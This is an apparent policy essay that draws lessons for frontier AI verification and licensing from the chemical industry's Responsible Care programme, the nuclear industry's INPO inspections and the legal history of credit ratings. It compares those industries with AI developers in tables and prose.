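| What the verifier judges | Whether the developer achieves the government's goal | Whether a model or developer follows best practice | The risks of a system, by methods the verifier proposes | Compliance, and whether the safety policy is adequate |
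| Who sets the standard | Government sets the goal, verifiers the methods | Mostly the verifier | No required level of safety | The act, with standards from the centre |

The same two representatives have also worked on the FRONTIER Act, but as of November they had not agreed on the reporting and audit requirements Trahan wanted to add. Congress has apparently passed neither bill. If Congress gave the licensing work to the existing American testing centre, the centre would need far more money and staff before it could credibly threaten to revoke a licence.

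## Chemicals, nuclear power and credit ratings

The oldest AI safety policies date from 2023, so nobody knows how well such norms last, but older industries have longer records. American chemical companies adopted a common safety code in 1989, but it proved weak, and for years it didn't require outside checks on compliance. Nuclear operators founded a body in 1979 that inspects and grades their plants, and the nuclear standards held while the industry kept revising them. Financial regulators wrote private credit ratings into federal rules in 1975. Those rules froze, and regulators have spent much of the time since 2010 removing the ratings from them.

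### The chemical industry's code

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), report that favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Most of the public did not distinguish one company from another, so no company could repair its reputation alone. In October 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, created a programme called Responsible Care and required all of its approximately 180 member companies to adopt it.

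The programme's ten principles and six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no performance targets. The pollution code's goal of "ongoing reduction" of waste, for instance, had no figure attached, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had expelled nobody by the time of the study.

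King and Lenox tested whether members of the programme cut pollution faster than other chemical companies. Their data came from the toxic emissions reports that American factories above a certain size must file with the federal government, and covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. The programme included 130 of these companies in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

The study weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, because a simple count of pounds would have treated food colouring like chlorine gas. The weights were based on the smallest spill of each chemical that a factory must report, so a pound of a chemical with a one-pound limit counted as much as 5,000 pounds of one with a 5,000-pound limit. For each year, the study estimated what a factory of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and scored each factory by how far above or below that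 level it was. A company's score was the average of its factories' scores, weighted by factory size.

Companies that joined were larger and better known, and they polluted more than similar companies. Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, but after joining, members improved their scores more slowly than non-members did. The yearly rate of reduction was about 10.8 percentage points higher after 1990 than before among non-members, compared with about 1.7 points higher among members.

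The study's evidence that members improved no faster than other companies is stronger than its evidence that they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the members' slower improvement was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

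### Why a weak programme attracts poor performers

Suppose membership costs a company $1 million a year in fees and paperwork. A clean company with a good reputation would gain only $500,000 from belonging, so it stays out. A dirty company that expects lawsuits and protests would gain $3 million, because it can point to its membership when something goes wrong, so it joins. Cleaning up its factories would cost another $10 million, and it doesn't do this because nobody checks. If inspectors could expel it for failing to clean up, membership would cost it $11 million and still bring in only $3 million, so it would stay out.

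Economists call this adverse selection. It explains only part of the programme's membership. Large and famous companies also joined, probably because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

Responsible Care does seem to have protected the chemical industry's reputation. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to the others after a major industry crisis, and less after the programme began. An industry can therefore benefit from a safety code even if the code does little to reduce its pollution. When AI developers publish similar policies, legislators have reason to ask for evidence of results before they feel reassured.

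### What outside auditors added

The association reformed the programme in 2002. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it responded to Lenox's findings by saying that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system. From 2005, it also required members to get certified by outside auditors.

Certification seems to have made little difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities. Neither result rules out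 a small benefit.

A likely reason is that the auditors certified management systems, as they do under ISO 14001, the international standard that the association combined with its own requirements. An auditor can confirm that a plant sets targets, trains its staff and reviews its progress, even if the targets are easy. Auditors under the White House Accord will similarly check whether controls work as the company intended.

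The programme had a better record on accidents in its early years. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A second method gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents, so the estimate depends heavily on the method. Companies may have taken accidents more seriously than emissions because an explosion damages their own plants, whereas pollution mostly affects the neighbours. If so, AI developers will probably follow a voluntary norm more faithfully when a breach would damage their own systems than when it would mainly harm other people.

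### How nuclear operators came to inspect one another

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident caused no known deaths, but investors marked down electrical utilities as a group, and Barnett and King note that regulators had approved no new American nuclear plant in the decades since. By the end of the year, the operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit organisation funded by their membership dues. "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee," its founding chairman later said, explaining why they had founded it.

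*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) takes its title from that remark, which federal law made almost literally true. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute. The maximum contribution is now more than $150 million per reactor. Each operator therefore has a financial interest in how safely the others run their plants.

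INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. In 2011 it was inspecting 104 reactors run by 26 utilities at 66 sites, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. The teams include experienced staff from other utilities, who can recognise a badly run control room because they work in control rooms themselves. They watch operators at work, compare what they see with INPO's published objectives, and explain their findings to the plant's managers. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

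The people who control the plant's budget learn its grade, although the public does not. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that chief executives had to attend a meeting to discuss the evaluations of one another's plants. Michael Morris, who ran American Electric Power, said he always knew what was happening at his company's two Michigan reactors but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units in Ohio.

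A poor grade can also raise a reactor's insurance premium, so INPO can put financial pressure on operators without fining them. In *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015), James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists insurance rates among the sources of its authority. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that insurers use INPO's standards to decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge.

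### The regulator in the background

People who know INPO disagree about how much credit the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), deserves for its success. Claims Journal credits chief executives and private criticism by peers rather than federal authority. King and Lenox report that Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", which could punish an operator that ignored its peers. They add that INPO twice chose to show the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down.

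The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania offers some support for both views. The NRC closed it in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The following January, INPO sent the owner, Philadelphia Electric, a scathing letter about its management. The company's president resigned within weeks, and its chief executive retired early. The industry's criticism helped to remove them, but they might have found it easier to ignore if the NRC had not closed the plant.

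The two bodies also divide the work in a way that makes standards less likely to freeze. The NRC enforces minimum requirements, while INPO sets higher standards and can change them without waiting for a federal rule. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the damage in time. INPO responded with its *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004), which built on its earlier guidance, and replaced them with a longer set in 2012. The NRC's minimum requirements stayed in force throughout, so operators still had to meet them whatever INPO changed.

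### Did INPO make the plants safer?

The plants became more reliable. American reactors produced 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000, according to federal energy statistics. Ellis's figures for a similar measure stay at about 91% from 2007 to 2014. Reliability is only indirect evidence of safety, though a plant that seldom shuts down unexpectedly puts less strain on its emergency systems. The United States has not had another accident on the scale of Three Mile Island.

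This improvement wasn't all due to INPO. Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation who thinks INPO is more effective than the NRC, attributes much of the 1980s rise in output to growing demand for electricity, which let operators run plants they had previously held back. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that later gains followed the deregulation of electricity markets and the sale of plants to companies that specialised in running them. Operators also learned from experience. Even INPO's head of strategy, Jeff Place, gives utilities "the bulk of the credit" in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

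Researchers could compare members of Responsible Care with companies outside it, but they cannot do the same for INPO because every American nuclear utility belongs to it. Camacho cites 1998 modelling from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that associated INPO's work with fewer unexpected shutdowns, and Rees credits INPO with a large part in the industry's transformation. The evidence makes it likely that INPO helped, but does not show how much.

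### Secrecy and closeness

People who live near a reactor can't find out its INPO grade. INPO had given copies of its reports to the NRC, and a campaign group tried to obtain them through freedom of information law. In 1992, a federal appeals court ruled in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* that the NRC could keep them confidential, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally publish them. Secrecy makes operators more likely to admit mistakes to inspectors, but it also means that the public has to trust INPO and the NRC to act on a bad grade.

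INPO's structure makes that trust harder to give. According to NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, INPO's board at the time consisted of twelve chief executives and two presidents of the utilities it inspects. INPO also wrote part of *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), the country's official safety report to other governments, which lists INPO and the NRC as joint preparers. The NRC relies on INPO to accredit training programmes for plant staff. It may find it hard to criticise the judgement of an organisation it depends on this much.

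That dependence is growing as INPO membership becomes less certain. Camacho reports that the NRC plans to inspect plants less often, and that its chairman, Ho Nieh, has justified such plans by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. He calls INPO's reviews "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". But only one of the nine start-ups in a federal programme for new reactor designs had joined INPO's programme for suppliers by April 2026. Another, Aalo Atomics, said it needed to better understand how the NRC would oversee commercial microreactors before committing fully. If the NRC inspects less because of INPO and newcomers stay out of INPO, some reactors could receive less scrutiny from both.

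### How credit ratings entered the law

Credit ratings show what can go wrong when a government makes private judgements part of its rules. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, with AAA as the highest grade. Securities firms must hold capital against losses, and when they calculate that capital, they have to deduct part of the value of the bonds they own. In 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) changed its rule to allow a smaller deduction for bonds with good ratings from at least two "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations".

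Suppose the deduction was 7% for a well-rated bond and 15% for one without the ratings. A firm with $100 million of bonds would deduct $7 million if they were well rated and $15 million if they weren't, so good ratings would free $8 million for other uses. The firm had a reason to want rated bonds even if it thought the agencies were often wrong, so a company that wanted to sell bonds to such firms had to buy ratings.

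The SEC did not define "nationally recognized" in the rule. Its staff approved the three leading agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, and judged later applicants largely by whether the market already relied on them. This made it hard for new agencies to enter, because they needed recognition to attract the customers they had to have to be recognized. The SEC approved four more agencies by the early 1990s, but mergers had reduced the total to the original three by the end of 2000. Congress did not set out a clear procedure for approval until 2006.

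Other rules came to depend on ratings, including those for banks, insurers and money market funds. These rules stayed in place as confidence in the agencies fell. The agencies rated the energy company Enron as a safe investment until four days before it went bankrupt in December 2001. The SEC asked in 2003 whether it should stop using their ratings, but it continued to use them. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006, according to the official inquiry into the financial crisis. When the SEC proposed in 2008 to remove many of the references to ratings from its rules, the objectors included fund managers, who had built their own procedures around the ratings.

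The legal references were not the only cause of those errors. Borrowers chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies badly underestimated how far house prices could fall across the country. Their ratings of ordinary corporate bonds proved much more reliable. But the rules sustained demand for ratings that investors might otherwise have stopped trusting, and gave better competitors little chance to replace the agencies.

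### Taking the ratings out again

Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to review their rules for references to credit ratings within one year, and to replace those references with other standards. Replacing them took much longer. Bank regulators finished most of their replacements in 2012 and 2013. The SEC changed its 1975 capital rule at the end of 2013 and its money market fund rule in 2015, and it removed ratings from its rules on trading during share and bond offerings only in 2023.

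Under the new rules, a firm generally judges for itself whether a bond carries little risk, following written procedures that regulators can inspect. These rules allow more methods than the old ones but are harder to enforce, because two firms can reach different answers about the same bond. A small firm with few analysts might still rely on the rating agencies, and the rules allow it to consult their ratings.

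The Act also left many uses of ratings alone. State insurance regulators still use them, and they still appear in private contracts and investment funds' policies. In 2020, the Federal Reserve used ratings to decide which companies qualified for its pandemic lending. The three largest agencies still account for more than 90% of outstanding ratings. Congress removed most of the references to ratings from federal rules, but by then the agencies no longer needed those references to keep their market position.

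A government that approves AI verifiers could repeat this mistake if it chooses them by reputation. California already requires registered auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards" where suitable ones exist, wording close to the SEC's. The risk would be lower if verifiers had to requalify regularly by finding planted faults, because a newcomer with a better method could then win approval without being well known.

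### What carries over to AI

After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, a presidential commission recommended that oil companies set up a body similar to INPO. It argued, in a passage quoted in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, that the industry's reputation depended on "its lowest-performing members". Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* warned that joint action could raise antitrust problems and expose trade secrets. The industry did create a safety centre in 2011, but placed it inside its own lobbying organisation, the American Petroleum Institute, so a shared disaster was not enough to produce another INPO.

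AI developers meet some of the conditions that helped INPO and lack others.

| Condition | Chemicals | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | About 1,500, most outside the programme | 26 utilities, all in INPO | About a dozen large developers |
| Shared reputation | Strong after Bhopal | Very strong | Partial |
| A common accident | Bhopal | Three Mile Island | The break-ins of 2026, with less damage to the industry so far |
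| Stable technology | Mature but varied | Yes, until the new designs | No |
| Existing regulator | Yes, but it did not enforce the code | Yes, and it can close a plant | In Europe, but no federal licensing body in the United States |

The most encouraging similarity is the small number of firms. A dozen chief executives can meet in one room, and each would notice if another stayed away. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws on nuclear power and aviation to argue that industry bodies can serve an important function for frontier AI. But the group has to include newcomers. INPO is now struggling with them, and DeepSeek and Alibaba have joined neither the Seoul commitments nor the European code.

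AI developers depend less on each other's reputations than nuclear utilities do. Households could not switch to another nuclear utility after Three Mile Island, but a business that loses faith in one AI company can buy from a rival the same day. A developer may therefore gain from a competitor's accident. Regulators have distinguished between the companies less than customers can. The FTC and the European Commission questioned both OpenAI and Anthropic after the summer's break-ins, although California sued only OpenAI.

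Those break-ins could still change AI developers' behavior as Three Mile Island changed that of nuclear operators. That accident killed no one, but it threatened the whole industry's business. The White House Accord came less than three months after the attack on Hugging Face, sooner than INPO followed Three Mile Island, but it did not create an inspectorate. The signatories may not yet fear one another's mistakes enough to pay for one.

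The largest difference between the nuclear and AI industries is their technology. Ellis says American reactors are essentially identical and their operators have no secrets from one another, so an inspector from one plant can judge another and adopt what works there. AI developers compete through methods they hide, and those methods change within months. An OpenAI engineer could not inspect Anthropic without learning things Anthropic would never willingly show a rival. METR's staff can do some of this work because they belong to neither company. Developers could also exchange reports of accidents and near misses more easily than agree on a grade, since a warning about a badly sealed test environment stays useful even after the models change.

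King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", which American AI policy is weakest at providing. METR is informed but can't penalise anyone. State attorneys general can sue, but they rely on the companies' own reports for much of their information. The European AI Office can carry out inspections and impose large fines, though its power over models still in testing is disputed. At Peach Bottom, the NRC had both the information and the power to act, and could close a working reactor because of what it had learned about the control room.

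Some of the missing conditions depend on law as well as technology. Nuclear operators share the cost of one another's accidents partly because Congress made them liable for it. A legislature could also make AI developers contribute to a common fund, which would give each a financial reason to care how its rivals test their models. The contributions would have to be large enough to matter to a company competing for the lead, and careful developers would object to paying for careless ones. Nuclear operators had the same objection, and INPO gave them a way to press careless operators to improve.
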